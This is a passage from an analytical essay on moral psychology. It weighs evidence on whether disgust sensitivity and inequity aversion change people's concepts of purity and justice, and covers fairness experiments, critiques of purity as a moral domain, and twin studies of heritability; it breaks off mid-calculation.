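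The experiments so far can't distinguish these two dislikes, because nobody in them has earned anything, so an equal split is also the obvious fair split. To separate the two, researchers have people work for the money first. Fehr and Charness describe a 1973 experiment in which pairs of Austrian army recruits earned money together and one recruit then divided it. When one recruit had done 62.5% of the work and the other 37.5%, the better performers took 54.5% of the money on average and the worse performers took 42.7%. Both groups took between an equal share and the share they had earned, as if both equality and earnings mattered to them. Early experiments of this kind often deceived participants about their partners, but later ones without deception also found that people respect what others have earned.

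People also disagree about what counts as earning something. In an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2007), which Fehr and Charness describe in detail, participants decided how much to invest. Some had been lucky enough to get a high rate of return, which quadrupled their investment, while the others only doubled theirs. The researchers then paired people up and had each decide how to divide the pair's total earnings. Suppose Ruth invests 100 and turns it into 400, while Owen invests 50 and turns it into 100. They have 500 between them, and there are at least three ways to divide it fairly:

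| Idea of fairness | Ruth | Owen | Share of participants in 2007 | In a 2013 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same | 250 | 250 | 43.5% | 22.5% |
| People get a share in proportion to what they invested | 333 | 167 | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| People keep what their investment produced | 400 | 100 | 18.4% | 35.0% |

The shares are estimates from a statistical model that assumes everyone holds one of these three ideas, and they clearly vary between groups of students. Still, the experiment shows why it is risky to infer how much people care about fairness from what they keep. Cappelen's team assumed that people lose utility as they move away from the division they consider fair:

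U = y − γ(y − f)² / (2X)

Here y is what a person keeps, f is what she considers her fair share, X is the total, and γ measures how much fairness matters to her. She does best by keeping f + X/γ. If Ruth thinks people should keep what their investment produced and cares a great deal about fairness, she will keep almost exactly 400. If she thinks everyone should get the same but doesn't care very much about fairness, with a γ of about 3.3, she will also keep 400. Keeping 400 could therefore come from a strong commitment to the first idea of fairness or a weak commitment to the second.

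Many surveys have a similar problem because they treat fairness as a single value. On the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Ruth and Owen could have had the same fairness score while disagreeing about almost every question of economic justice. The 2023 version avoids this by measuring equality and proportionality separately.

### Justice or only a policy?

The question for Caven is whether inequity aversion makes people more likely to adopt Owen's understanding of justice. Fehr, Epper and Senn describe a later study that bears on this fairly directly. Researchers again sorted people into inequality-averse, altruistic and selfish types, then had them compete in a tournament decided by either luck or performance. When luck decided the winner, inequality-averse and altruistic people gave up money to make the outcome more equal. When performance decided, many winners kept more than half,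 and many losers let the winner have more. Selfish people mostly took as much as they could in both cases.

So people who dislike unequal shares when nobody has earned anything may accept them when somebody has. This is a problem for the idea that inequity aversion leads people to think justice requires equal wealth. It suggests that this aversion makes people care about fair shares, while something else determines which shares they consider fair. Ruth could be just as inequity-averse as Owen and oppose his wealth tax because she thinks most rich people earned their money.

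The Swiss survey supports this to some extent. Inequality-averse people supported redistribution more if they thought luck and inheritance matter more for success, and less if they thought effort matters more. Fehr and colleagues found no such relationship among selfish people and concluded that beliefs about luck and effort matter only to people who care about others. That is plausible and fits the tournament results, but the survey included only 121 selfish people. The estimates for them are too imprecise to rule out a relationship as strong as the one among inequality-averse people.

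A person can also support redistribution without thinking that justice requires it. She might want a wealth tax because hospitals need the money, or because she worries that very rich people have too much political power. Or she might think that large fortunes are unjust but oppose the tax because she expects the rich to move abroad. The Swiss and Danish surveys measured what people wanted the government to do, not whether they considered the existing distribution unjust. They found a link between inequity aversion and support for a policy, which is a weaker result than Caven claims.

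A better test would measure inequity aversion with the Danish tasks and then describe three rich people to each participant, one who inherited a fortune, one who won it in a lottery and one who made it by building a company. For each, participants would say whether it is unjust that this person has so much more than others, and separately whether the government should tax the fortune. If inequity aversion leads people to understand justice as equality, the most inequity-averse people should be more likely than others to call all three fortunes unjust. If they object only to the inheritance and the lottery win, they care about equality of unearned wealth, which is compatible with Ruth's view that people who earned their money may keep it.

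## Do these dispositions change what a moral word means, or only how much it counts?

Someone who calls only the inheritance unjust may care more about injustice than someone who calls all three fortunes unjust. Caven thinks feelings affect both what people count as a violation of a value and how much the violation matters to them. Most of the evidence so far concerns how strongly people condemn acts or support policies, which depends on both.

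### Weight and violation

A simple formula separates the two. Suppose each of a person's values has a weight, w, and that she thinks an act, a, violates each value to some degree, v(a), from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Her condemnation of the act is the sum over all her values:

C(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + w₃v₃(a) + …

Suppose Ruth gives purity a weight of 0.5 and thinks a one-night stand violates it to degree 0.4. Her sister Anna gives purity a weight of 0.25 but thinks a one-night stand violates it to degree 0.8. If nothing else about the act bothers them, both condemn it at 0.2, and they would give the same answer on a survey. But if both think sex in a church violates purity completely, Ruth condemns it at 0.5 and Anna at 0.25.

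Asking about more acts doesn't always solve the problem. If Anna thought every act was twice as impure as Ruth did, and gave purity half the weight, the sisters would judge every act the same way. But a difference in weight alone multiplies a person's condemnation of every purity violation by the same factor. So if Ruth condemns casual sex twice as strongly as sacrilege, and Owen condemns sacrilege twice as strongly as casual sex, they can't differ only in weight, provided that only purity is at stake. Weight also makes no difference if an act doesn't violate the value at all. Owen thinks purity is about keeping drugs out of one's body, so however much he cares about purity, it gives him no reason to condemn a one-night stand.

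Easily disgusted people condemn purity violations somewhat more than others do. If they only give purity more weight, their condemnation of all purity violations should rise in proportion. If they understand purity differently, it should rise much more for some violations than for others. Researchers who average ratings across violations can't distinguish these two patterns.

### Nine meanings of purity

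The formula treats purity as a single value. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, argue that it isn't one. They reviewed 158 papers, published between 1990 and 2019, that defined moral purity, and found about nine meanings:

| Meaning of purity | Share of papers | Example from a definition or questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding what is disgusting | 87% | Whether someone did something disgusting |
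| Avoiding infection | 82% | Eating rotten meat |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 78% | Having an incestuous relationship |
| Keeping to the natural order | 55% | Whether someone did something unnatural |
| Respecting God | 51% | Following religious beliefs |
| Protecting the soul | 50% | Signing a paper that sells one's soul |
| Self-control | 25% | Whether someone could control their desires |
| Being moral in general | 23% | Not lying or gossiping |
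| Having pure thoughts | 15% | Meditating to keep impure thoughts away |

About 96% of the definitions of purity combined at least two of these meanings, and the average definition combined between three and four. In 116 papers, the definition didn't fully match how researchers measured purity. For example, they might define purity as protecting the soul and then ask about infection.

Gray and colleagues attribute this to the fact that psychologists came to study purity by looking for wrongs that hurt nobody. About three-quarters of the definitions contrast purity with harm, but knowing that a wrong is not harmful tells us very little about what makes it wrong. Harm and loyalty seem more coherent. Americans rated purity violations as less similar to one another than harm violations or loyalty violations were.

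Disagreement among psychologists about what purity means makes the surveys harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that ordinary people disagree about it too. Gray and colleagues point out that purity questionnaires mostly cover conservative concerns, such as chastity. If researchers asked whether yoga is an important purifying practice, purity would probably look like a liberal concern. This leaves two explanations for why groups differ. On the "purity for some" view, only some people moralize purity at all, which is an extreme difference in weight. On the "purity for all" view, everyone does, but people disagree about which acts defile, which is a difference in concept. Gray and colleagues find more support for the second view, since liberals seem to care about purity more than conservatives do when the questions are about the environment. If they are right, a researcher who measures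 purity by asking about chastity can't tell whether easily disgusted people care more about purity or are just more likely to think it includes sex.

Their critique also raises a deeper problem for Caven. Ruth thinks purity is about sex, and Owen thinks it is about drugs. If purity is one value, they have different concepts of it. But if chastity and bodily health are two values that share a name, Ruth may simply give more weight to chastity and Owen more weight to health. So whether disgust changes the concept of purity depends on whether purity is a single concept.

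### Disgust or harm

Defenders of Moral Foundations Theory think that an evolved concern with infection unites the different meanings of purity, and that cultures extend this concern to new things, such as sacrilege. They would therefore expect a varied list. But if disgust is what purity violations have in common, people should respond to them with more disgust than any other feeling, and with more disgust than they feel at other wrongs.

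The evidence is mixed. Gray and colleagues describe a study in which people listened to recordings of purity violations while researchers watched their faces. Listeners showed anger, and even smiled, more often than they showed disgust. In another study, Gray's group gave people propranolol, a drug that dampens the body's response to emotion. The drug did not directly make people more lenient about purity violations, but it had an indirect effect through how disgusting the acts seemed. This gives disgust some role, though people's views about harm also predicted how strongly they condemned the acts. Kollareth and Russell (2023), in *Purity is not a distinct moral domain*, reject disgust and two other proposed signs of purity. They argue that purity violations are not special in seeming to taint the soul, or in being judged with less regard to intent.

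Gray and colleagues think harm explains these judgments better. In their theory, people condemn an act to the extent that they see someone intentionally damaging someone vulnerable, and they can see this even when researchers see no victim. For example, after reading about someone rubbing feces on a Bible, participants rated a child as showing more suffering. When people rated how harmful and how impure various wrongs were, the two ratings correlated at 0.89. With a correlation this high, researchers can hardly tell from a survey whether someone condemns an act for its impurity or for its harm.

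However, participants in that study also rated the harmful acts as more impure than the acts researchers had chosen for their impurity. Gray and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes use "impure" to mean "immoral". People may use "harmful" just as loosely. The correlation of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that concerns about purity are really concerns about harm, because it could reflect people using both words to express disapproval.

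Harm explains moral judgments better where people have specific beliefs about who gets hurt. In the anthropologist Richard Shweder's interviews, Hindu Brahmins in India condemned a son who eats chicken soon after his father's death. They believed that this keeps the father's soul from the afterlife. Americans who don't condemn the son might share the Brahmins' concept of harm and give it the same weight, but not believe that eating chicken affects the dead. The degree of violation in the formula therefore depends on factual beliefs as well as concepts, so researchers have to separate those two as well.

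One good reply from defenders of purity draws on Rottman and Young (2019), who found that people's judgments of harmful acts depend heavily on how often someone commits them and how much damage results, while judgments of purity violations depend on this much less. Starving ten goats is worse than starving one, but a man who has sex with a goat once has already done most of what people object to. If people condemned both acts for the harm they see in them, it would be odd for quantity to matter so much more in one case. Gray and colleagues respond that sex with a goat is much rarer than cruelty, so we can infer more about the man's character from a single instance. Repeating the experiment with common purity violations, such as casual sex, and rare forms of cruelty would help settle this.

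The other reply, from an article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, is that the harm theory may leave part of the disagreement unexplained. If liberals and conservatives disagree because they see different acts as harmful, we still need to know why they do, and disgust is one possible explanation. If Ruth's disgust leads her to see casual sex as harmful, it has changed which acts fall under her concept of harm. Caven would then be right that feelings can change moral concepts, though the concept here would be harm, not purity. This would also fit the finding by Schein and colleagues that perceived harm often accounts for the link between disgust and condemnation.

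### Rules that protect self-control

*Moral disciplining* (Fitouchi, André and Baumard, 2022) explains many purity rules through people's concern with self-control, without giving disgust or direct harm a central role. Cooperation requires people to resist temptation. Someone who keeps a promise or stays faithful to a partner gives up an immediate reward for a longer relationship. On this account, people therefore want partners with self-control, and they believe that heavy drinking, gluttony and casual sex weaken it. They condemn these pleasures because they expect those who indulge to become less trustworthy.

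In *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control*, Fitouchi and Nettle (2025) tested this in five preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people. Participants thought that someone who began to indulge more in sex, food, alcohol and inactivity would become more likely to cheat, apparently because they expected the person to lose self-control. In the last experiment, participants read about a scientific trial in which researchers made one group indulge more than an otherwise similar group. They still expected the indulgent group to cheat more, which suggests that they were not just guessing what sort of person overindulges. Across the experiments, people who held these beliefs more strongly tended to condemn harmless pleasures more.

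This is good evidence that people connect indulgence with cheating, but weaker evidence that the connection causes them to condemn indulgence, since someone who already disapproves of casual sex may be more willing to believe that it makes people dishonest. People's views about rules were also more complicated than the theory might suggest. They thought that relaxing a village's rules on sex, food and alcohol would reduce cooperation, but they viewed enforcing puritanical prohibitions even more negatively.

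If this account is right, Ruth may condemn casual sex because she thinks it makes people unreliable. She and Owen could then have the same concept of reliability, give it the same weight, and differ only in how they expect casual sex to affect it. Ruth's disgust sensitivity would matter only if it affected that expectation.

But self-control can't explain every purity rule. In *Purity is still a problem* (2023), DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff point out that nobody thinks eating chicken after a funeral or rolling in urine makes a person less likely to repay a loan. They explain the remaining cases as abstract harms, which some people see and others don't. For example, one person who catches as many fish as possible may do no noticeable damage, but if everyone did the same there would be no fish left. DiMaggio and colleagues think puritans reason this way about drugs and unusual sex. This makes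 the harm theory more flexible but also harder to test, since almost any act would hurt someone if everyone did it all the time. Defenders of Moral Foundations Theory also object to reducing purity to cooperation. They note that sight and hearing are different senses, even though all our senses evolved to tell us about the world.

### How much concepts differ between people

Caven's claim about concepts assumes that people who use the same moral word can understand it differently. This is plausible, because people seem to understand even words for animals differently. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions about a single animal or politician, then answered them again. Their two answers matched 88% of the time, so few of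 them were guessing. But two people picked at random agreed on only about half of the questions.

The researchers then used a statistical model to group people who answered alike. The model adds a group only if this explains the answers much better. They found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept, and between 9 and 19 versions of the concept of each politician. The chance that two random people shared a version was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. People were mostly unaware of these differences and tended to expect about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as whether a finch is smart, found a similar number of versions.

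However, these differences may partly be differences in how much weight people give each feature. Two people can know the same facts about penguins and still disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, because one cares more about feathers and the other about swimming. Marti and colleagues also didn't test any moral words, so people might agree more about justice than about Joe Biden, or much less.

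The psychologist Nick Haslam's group has come closer to measuring moral concepts. Haslam noticed that concepts such as trauma and bullying have broadened in recent decades to include new kinds of cases and milder ones. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) introduced a way to measure whether individuals also differ in how broadly they apply such concepts. The scale consists of 40 short stories about possible cases of bullying, prejudice, trauma and mental disorder. In one, a 15-year-old named Danny moves to another state and finds it hard to make friends, and readers rate how far they agree that this is an example of trauma. They don't rate whether anyone did wrong, so the scale measures what people include in a concept but not how much it matters to them.

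People with a broad concept of bullying also tended to have broad concepts of the other three. Among 301 Americans, this breadth correlated at 0.44 with how much people emphasized harm on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and at −0.03 with how much they emphasized purity. So people who care more about harm also tend to see it in more places, but caring about harm and defining it broadly are far from identical. The link between them remained after McGrath and Haslam controlled for a general tendency to stretch categories, such as counting chess as a sport.

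Some feelings also went with broader concepts of harm. Among 339 Australian students, sympathy for people in trouble correlated with breadth at 0.21, while skill at seeing things from another person's point of view was not linked to it. In the American sample, guilt at being better off than others for no reason, which resembles a dislike of having more, correlated with breadth at 0.17. Both links are weak, and neither feeling clearly predicted breadth once the researchers controlled for other traits, such as gender and political views. These concepts also concerned harm, whereas Caven expects inequity aversion to affect people's concept of justice.

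None of this work connects disgust sensitivity with what people understand by purity, or inequity aversion with what they understand by justice. Caven's claim that these dispositions change moral concepts therefore has very little direct evidence, though the studies show that researchers could test it.

### A test that separates them

For purity, researchers could first measure how easily people are disgusted by things like mold, leaving out anything about sex or morals. They would then ask how impure a wide range of acts are, without asking whether they are wrong. The list should include acts that conservatives tend to find impure, acts that liberals do, such as polluting a river, and some that only one theory can easily explain. For example, eating pizza off a corpse is disgusting but hardly a failure of self-control, while secretly eating three delicious cakes is self-indulgent but not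 very disgusting. The list should also include tax fraud, because people who call it impure are probably just using the word to mean "wrong".

Tse and Haslam (2023), in *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts*, used separate scales to measure how severe a problem must be before people call it a disorder and how many kinds of problem they include. Easily disgusted people could likewise call milder acts impure, or they could count more kinds of acts as impure, such as sexual ones. Caven's view that they understand purity as sexual restraint requires that they count more kinds. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need both mild and serious versions of each act.

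To measure weight, researchers would ask each person to compare impure acts with harmful ones until they found a pair she considered equally bad. If purity is all that is wrong with one act and harm is all that is wrong with the other, then for that pair:

w(purity) × v(impure act) = w(harm) × v(harmful act)

Suppose the sisters, Ruth and Anna, both think a one-night stand is as bad as a small theft, and both rate the theft's harmfulness at 0.2. Ruth rates the one-night stand's impurity at 0.4, so purity counts half as much as harm for her (0.2 ÷ 0.4). Anna rates it at 0.8, so purity counts only a quarter as much as harm for her (0.2 ÷ 0.8). Their verdicts are the same, but their impurity ratings show that they weigh purity differently, provided they use the rating scale in the same way. Researchers could check this by having everyone rate a few acts that hardly anyone disagrees about.

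If easily disgusted people rate more acts as impure, particularly sexual acts, then disgust sensitivity is associated with a different concept of purity. If they rate the same acts as impure but rank purity higher relative to harm, it is associated with giving purity more weight. Caven expects both. The researchers should also ask participants who each act hurts and whether the person doing it is likely to cheat others. If easily disgusted people differ only in their answers to these questions, the harm or self-control theory is probably closer to the truth.

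For justice, economists already have much of the method. In the investment experiment by Cappelen's team, Ruth might keep 400 of the 500 because she is strongly committed to letting people keep what they produce, or because she is only weakly committed to equal shares. If she plays again and her investment produces only 100 of the 500, the strong commitment to keeping what one produces will lead her to keep little more than 100, while the weak commitment to equal shares will still let her keep 400. Two decisions can therefore separate her idea of fairness from the weight she gives it. Researchers could combine several such decisions with the Danish measure of inequity aversion. If Caven's claim about concepts is right, the most inequity-averse people will more often favor equal shares, even when one person's investment produced most of the money. If they only stay closer to whichever division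 they already consider fair, their aversion affects how much justice counts with them but not what they think it is.

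## How much of the variation is genetic, and what is the rest?

Caven inferred from studies of political ideology that differences in disgust and inequity aversion are partly genetic, but other researchers have compared twins directly on disgust, fairness and moral values. Most found that genes influence all three. Caven's argument also requires that the same genes influence both a feeling and the value it supports, and far fewer researchers have studied this.

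### How twin studies work

Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary among people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how easily they are disgusted, researchers take the extra resemblance as a sign of genetic influence.

Suppose disgust scores correlate at 0.40 between identical twins and at 0.22 between fraternal twins. Let A be the share of the variation that goes with genetic differences, C the share that goes with the environment twins have in common, and E everything else. Identical twins share all of A and C, while fraternal twins share half of A and all of C:

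A + C = 0.40

½A + C = 0.22

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves ½A = 0.18, so genes account for 36% of the variation. The shared environment accounts for 4%, and the non-shared environment for the remaining 60%.

Some of that 60% may be measurement error. If people fill in a questionnaire carelessly, identical twins will get different scores even if their dispositions are the same, and the model counts this as non-shared environment. If a quarter of the total variance is error of this kind, only 75% reflects true differences, and genes account for 36/75 of that, or 48%. The shared environment then accounts for about 5% and the non-shared environment for 47%. Researchers who correct for error therefore report higher heritabilities than those who don't, even if their twins are equally alike.

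*The Heritability of Economic Preferences* (Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo, 2023) explains that the method assumes identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the trait. This assumption may be false. For example, identical twins may share more friends, and friends can influence each other's morals. If sharing more friends had by itself raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.35 to 0.40, the true heritability in the example would be 26%.

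The simple model also assumes that the effects of genes add up. When genes interact, identical twins can be more than twice as alike as fraternal twins, which the two equations don't allow. The model further assumes that parents don't choose partners who resemble them. If easily disgusted people tend to marry each other, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes, and researchers will underestimate the influence of genes and overestimate that of the home.

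Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA instead of twins, which usually gives much lower figures. Kettlewell and colleagues describe a study of more than 900,000 people in which genetic variants accounted for only 5% of the differences in whether people said they were willing to take risks. The figure rose to 16% when the researchers combined several questions about risky behavior. Twin studies that measured risk aversion through people's choices gave an average of 25%. Kettlewell and colleagues think the DNA estimates are probably too low, partly because they miss rare variants, though twin estimates could also be somewhat too high.

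A heritability of 36% means that genetic differences account for 36% of the variation in disgust sensitivity within a population, not that 36% of any one person's disgust comes from their genes. The figure can change when the population's circumstances do. It is also weak evidence about whether people can change, since poor eyesight, for example, is heritable but can be corrected with glasses.

Influences that everyone shares don't show up in these figures. If every Finnish child learns that feces are disgusting, that lesson can't explain why some Finns are more easily disgusted than others, though it may explain much of what Finns have in common. A low figure for the shared environment is therefore no evidence against the TEA model's claim that culture builds values. Heritability also doesn't show that a trait evolved for a purpose. Björn Wallace and colleagues, who studied twins in the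 ultimatum game, wrote that heritability measures variation around an average and gives no direct evidence of how evolution produced that average (quoted in *The Ultimatum Game*, 2007).

### Twin studies of disgust

Parents and children get similar scores for disgust sensitivity, which could reflect their shared genes as well as their shared home, as Tybur and colleagues point out in their 2018 review. Psychologists long thought that children learn their disgust sensitivity from their parents. When Haidt and his colleagues introduced the original Disgust Scale, they wrote that disgust sensitivity "appears to be the product of socialization".

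The first twin study of disgust was probably too small to detect a genetic influence. In the 1980s, researchers asked 38 pairs of identical twins and 34 pairs of fraternal twins how much they would like to eat food that had touched something else, such as a cookie that had fallen on the ground. Identical twins were not significantly more alike than fraternal twins, and the researchers concluded, in line with the older view, that heredity mattered very little compared with family. But Tybur and colleagues calculate that if genes influence disgust about as much as they influence neuroticism, a study this small had less than an 18% chance of detecting their effect.

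*The quantitative genetics of disgust sensitivity* (Sherlock, Zietsch and colleagues, 2016) used a much larger sample of 1,041 female twins and 170 of their siblings. These Finnish women's scores for pathogen disgust correlated at 0.49 between identical twins and 0.23 between fraternal twins. Because the second figure is slightly less than half of the first, the researchers attributed half of the variation to genes and none to the environment twins share. But the correlations came from only 131 identical and 100 fraternal pairs, so by the simple formula, sampling error could hide a shared environment that accounts for as much as a third of the variation.

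Later studies used larger samples. Tybur, Wesseldijk and Jern (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on disgust proneness, contamination sensitivity, and their covariance*, studied 7,199 twins and siblings and estimated the heritability of disgust proneness, meaning how readily people feel disgust, at 34%. Karinen, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2021), in *Sex, drugs, and genes*, estimated the heritability of sexual disgust at 41% in 8,118 Finns. So genes seem to account for between a third and a half of the differences in disgust, and for more if we exclude measurement error.

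This is good evidence for Caven's claim that the disposition is partly genetic, but parents may still teach their children something about disgust. Tybur and colleagues think people probably learn from others which things are infectious, even if this has little effect on how intensely they react. Such learning is also consistent with the TEA model, in which culture can add new triggers for a feeling.

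Sherlock and colleagues found that some genetic influences affected pathogen, sexual and moral disgust, while others affected only pathogen disgust or only sexual disgust. This supports treating pathogen and sexual disgust as separate dispositions. The influences common to all three could reflect a readiness to be disgusted by anything, but they could also reflect a tendency to feel everything strongly or to give high ratings. Landy and Piazza suspected that such a tendency was behind many of the links between disgust and morality. Sherlock and colleagues studied only women, so their results may not hold for men. *Sex differences in the etiology of disgust sensitivity* (2019), a preliminary analysis, found that the sources of disgust sensitivity differed between the sexes.

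### Refused offers and sensitivity to injustice

There is less evidence on inequity aversion. Wallace and colleagues had twins play the ultimatum game and recorded the lowest offer each would accept. *Genetics and Ultimatum Game* (2007) reports that these thresholds were significantly correlated between identical twins but not between fraternal twins, and that genes accounted for at least 40% of the variation. David Cesarini, one of the researchers, told MIT News (2007) that genes seemed to be a much more important source of variation than upbringing.

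But people refuse low offers partly out of anger at the proposer, so the genes involved may affect how strongly people retaliate rather than how much they mind having less. A single decision is also a noisy measure. Kettlewell and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of the variation in experimental measures of risk preferences is noise. If decisions in the ultimatum game are similarly noisy, genes could account for considerably more than 40% of the true differences between people.

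Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, reduced this problem by having 93 pairs of young Chinese twins respond to 48 offers each. They used a statistical model to separate the share a person initially considered fair from how much it bothered her to get less. This is close to the difference between a concept of fairness and the weight a person gives it. Genes accounted for about 41% of the variation in what people initially considered fair and about a third of the variation in how much getting less bothered them. The non-shared environment accounted for the rest. With so few pairs, chance could easily have moved either figure by 30 percentage points or more, but if both are right, genes influence what people think is fair as well as how much they care about it.

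Jin and colleagues also linked variants of a single gene, *DRD2*, to how quickly people adjusted to new levels of fairness. This result needs replication in a much larger sample, because most complex human traits depend on many genetic variants that each have a small effect.

Researchers have collected more data with a questionnaire about justice sensitivity, which measures how readily people notice and react to injustice. People answer from the perspective of a victim, an observer, a beneficiary and a perpetrator. They score higher on beneficiary sensitivity if, for example, they agree that they feel guilty when they are better off than others for no reason. Wang, Luo and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 244 pairs of Chinese twins aged 18 to 25 (*Heritability of justice sensitivity*, 2020). Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues gave a shorter version to 610 pairs of Norwegian twins with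 an average age of 65 (*Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled*, 2022).

| Sensitivity as | Norway: correlation, identical twins | Norway: correlation, fraternal twins | China: share from genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.35 | 0.17 | 27% |
| Observer | 0.29 | 0.12 | 21% |
| Beneficiary | 0.30 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Perpetrator | 0.26 | 0.16 | 23% |

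Most of the correlations between Norwegian fraternal twins are at most half those between identical twins. This again leaves little variation for the shared environment to explain, so genes account for roughly 25% to 35% of the variation in scores. The Chinese figures are similar, even though the two samples differ by about 45 years in age. However, the Chinese data can't rule out an influence of the shared environment on beneficiary sensitivity, the closest of the four to a dislike of having more than others. A model with no genetic influence, in which the shared environment accounts for 28% of the variation, fit those data nearly as well as the genetic model.

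Eftedal and colleagues then found two broader dispositions behind the four kinds of sensitivity, which they call principled and opportunistic. People high in the principled disposition are more sensitive to injustice of every kind. People high in the opportunistic disposition are more sensitive to injustice when they are the victim and less sensitive when they are the perpetrator. Heritability was 45% for the principled disposition and 69% for the opportunistic one. These figures are higher than those for the four separate scores, partly because the researchers counted only what the answers had in common, which removes much of the measurement error.

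Justice sensitivity isn't quite the same as inequity aversion. One victim-sensitivity item is about being angry when others are "undeservingly" better off, so Ruth and Owen could both agree with it while disagreeing about who deserves what. People who already care a lot about justice will score high, so the questionnaire partly measures the value that inequity aversion is supposed to explain.

*Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not* (Reimann, Schilke and Cook, 2017) did find an influence of the home. Female twins decided either how much of their own money to send to another player or how much of the other player's money to take. Genes, but not the shared environment, explained some of the differences in how much they sent, while the shared environment, but not genes, explained some of the differences in how much they took. Since two decisions about money that look fairly similar can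 have quite different origins, we can't assume that the same genetic influences affect people's views on a wealth tax and their choices in the ultimatum game.

### Twin studies of moral values

The results for moral values conflict more. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested Moral Foundations Theory on Australian twins and found little evidence that scores on the foundations were heritable. *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology* (Washburn, 2016) reports that over about 18 months the twins' political ideology was fairly stable, while their moral foundations changed considerably more. If concern about purity is neither lasting nor heritable, it would be hard to trace it to a disposition that is both.

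Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, objected that Smith's team had measured the foundations badly. Their first survey of the twins used only two items for each foundation, and three of the ten items were ones that Haidt's group had dropped from its own questionnaire. In Haidt's data from 28,596 people, the two-item scales had an average reliability (how well the items agree with one another, with a maximum of 1) of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the standard six-item scales. Smith's team measured ideology with 23 items. Haidt argued that this difference in measurement could make the foundations appear to change more than ideology between surveys.

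This is a strong objection, especially to the claim that moral foundations are unstable. But poor reliability should lower the estimate of heritability, not reduce it to zero. If the true heritability is 40% and reliability is 0.53, researchers should still find a heritability of about 21%, although they would need a large sample to detect it. The objection is weaker for purity than for the other foundations. By Haidt's own figures, the two purity items have a reliability of 0.69, so a true heritability of 40% would appear as about 28%. And in their second survey of the twins, Smith's team used a 20-item questionnaire, which Haidt accepts as adequate when researchers have no room for a longer one.

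Zakharin and Bates (2022) studied two twin samples, with 2,020 people in all, and got very different results. A broad concern for individuals, covering care and fairness, had a heritability of 49%, and a broad concern for the group, covering loyalty, authority and purity, had a heritability of 66%. Care, fairness and purity also each had genetic influences of their own. That last result matters most for Caven, since disgust is supposed to support purity in particular and not loyalty or authority.

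Zakharin and Bates also needed a general factor to explain why people who scored high on one foundation tended to score high on all of them. This factor was 40% heritable. They interpret it as overall moral concern, but some of it may be a habit of giving high ratings, which could also be heritable. Haidt noticed such a habit with questions that ask how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and thinks some people rate everything as relevant.

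A study of 273 pairs of German twins produced different results again. After correcting for measurement error, the researchers attributed 76% of the variation in concern about harm to genes. For purity, they attributed only 22% to genes, 33% to the shared environment and 45% to the non-shared environment. Variation in concern about loyalty and authority came mostly from the environment, shared and non-shared, whereas Zakharin and Bates had found that the broad concern behind them was highly heritable.

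These samples are too small to resolve the conflict, but the purity questions may explain part of it. *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that the purity items on the usual questionnaire measure two things. One is avoiding what is disgusting or unnatural. The other, which the researchers call sanctity, includes chastity and acting in ways God would approve of. Parents often raise their children in their own religion, so a questionnaire with more religious items could show a larger influence of the home. As far as I can tell, nobody has used twins to compare the two kinds of purity. If the first is more heritable and the second depends more on the home, that would help explain the results and suggest that disgust matters mainly to the first.

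The German result may also help explain why Ruth and Owen, who shared a town and a school but not parents, disagree about casual sex. If a third of the variation in purity comes from what children in the same family share, having different parents could explain a good part of their disagreement, even if neither Ruth nor Owen is unusually easy or hard to disgust.

After failing to find much heritability in moral foundations, Smith and one of his co-authors, Peter Hatemi, studied responses to moral dilemmas instead. In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020), they report consistent and significant evidence that these responses are heritable. This suggests that the questionnaire used in the earlier study may have been at fault. However, moral dilemmas mostly concern harm, so the finding provides little evidence about purity.

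Timothy Bates later studied how far people lean toward utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that he compared 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Heritability was 58% for wanting to help everyone impartially and 42% for being willing to harm some people for the greater good, with very little influence from the shared environment. The two had largely separate genetic influences, so people seem to inherit tendencies that lead them to accept or reject different parts of utilitarianism, rather than a leaning toward the whole view. Caven thinks genes influence political ideology in roughly the same way.

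The pattern holds for values more broadly. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of human values, such as openness to change and concern for others, and found significant heritabilities from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared environment generally had a weaker effect, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value. Purity may be an exception, but most moral values seem to be at least moderately heritable.

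### Do the same genes affect feelings and values?

Disgust sensitivity and concern for purity could both be heritable without sharing any genetic influences, just as height and musical talent could. Researchers check for shared influences by estimating a genetic correlation, which measures how strongly the genetic influences on one trait are correlated with those on another. It is 1 if a stronger genetic tendency toward disgust always comes with a proportionally stronger genetic tendency to care about purity, and 0 if the two tendencies are unrelated.

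The correlation that genes produce between two traits depends on this number and on both heritabilities:

correlation due to genes = √(heritability of disgust × heritability of purity) × genetic correlation

Suppose disgust has a heritability of 0.4, purity has a heritability of 0.3, and the genetic correlation is 0.5. Then:

√(0.4 × 0.3) × 0.5 ≈ 0.17

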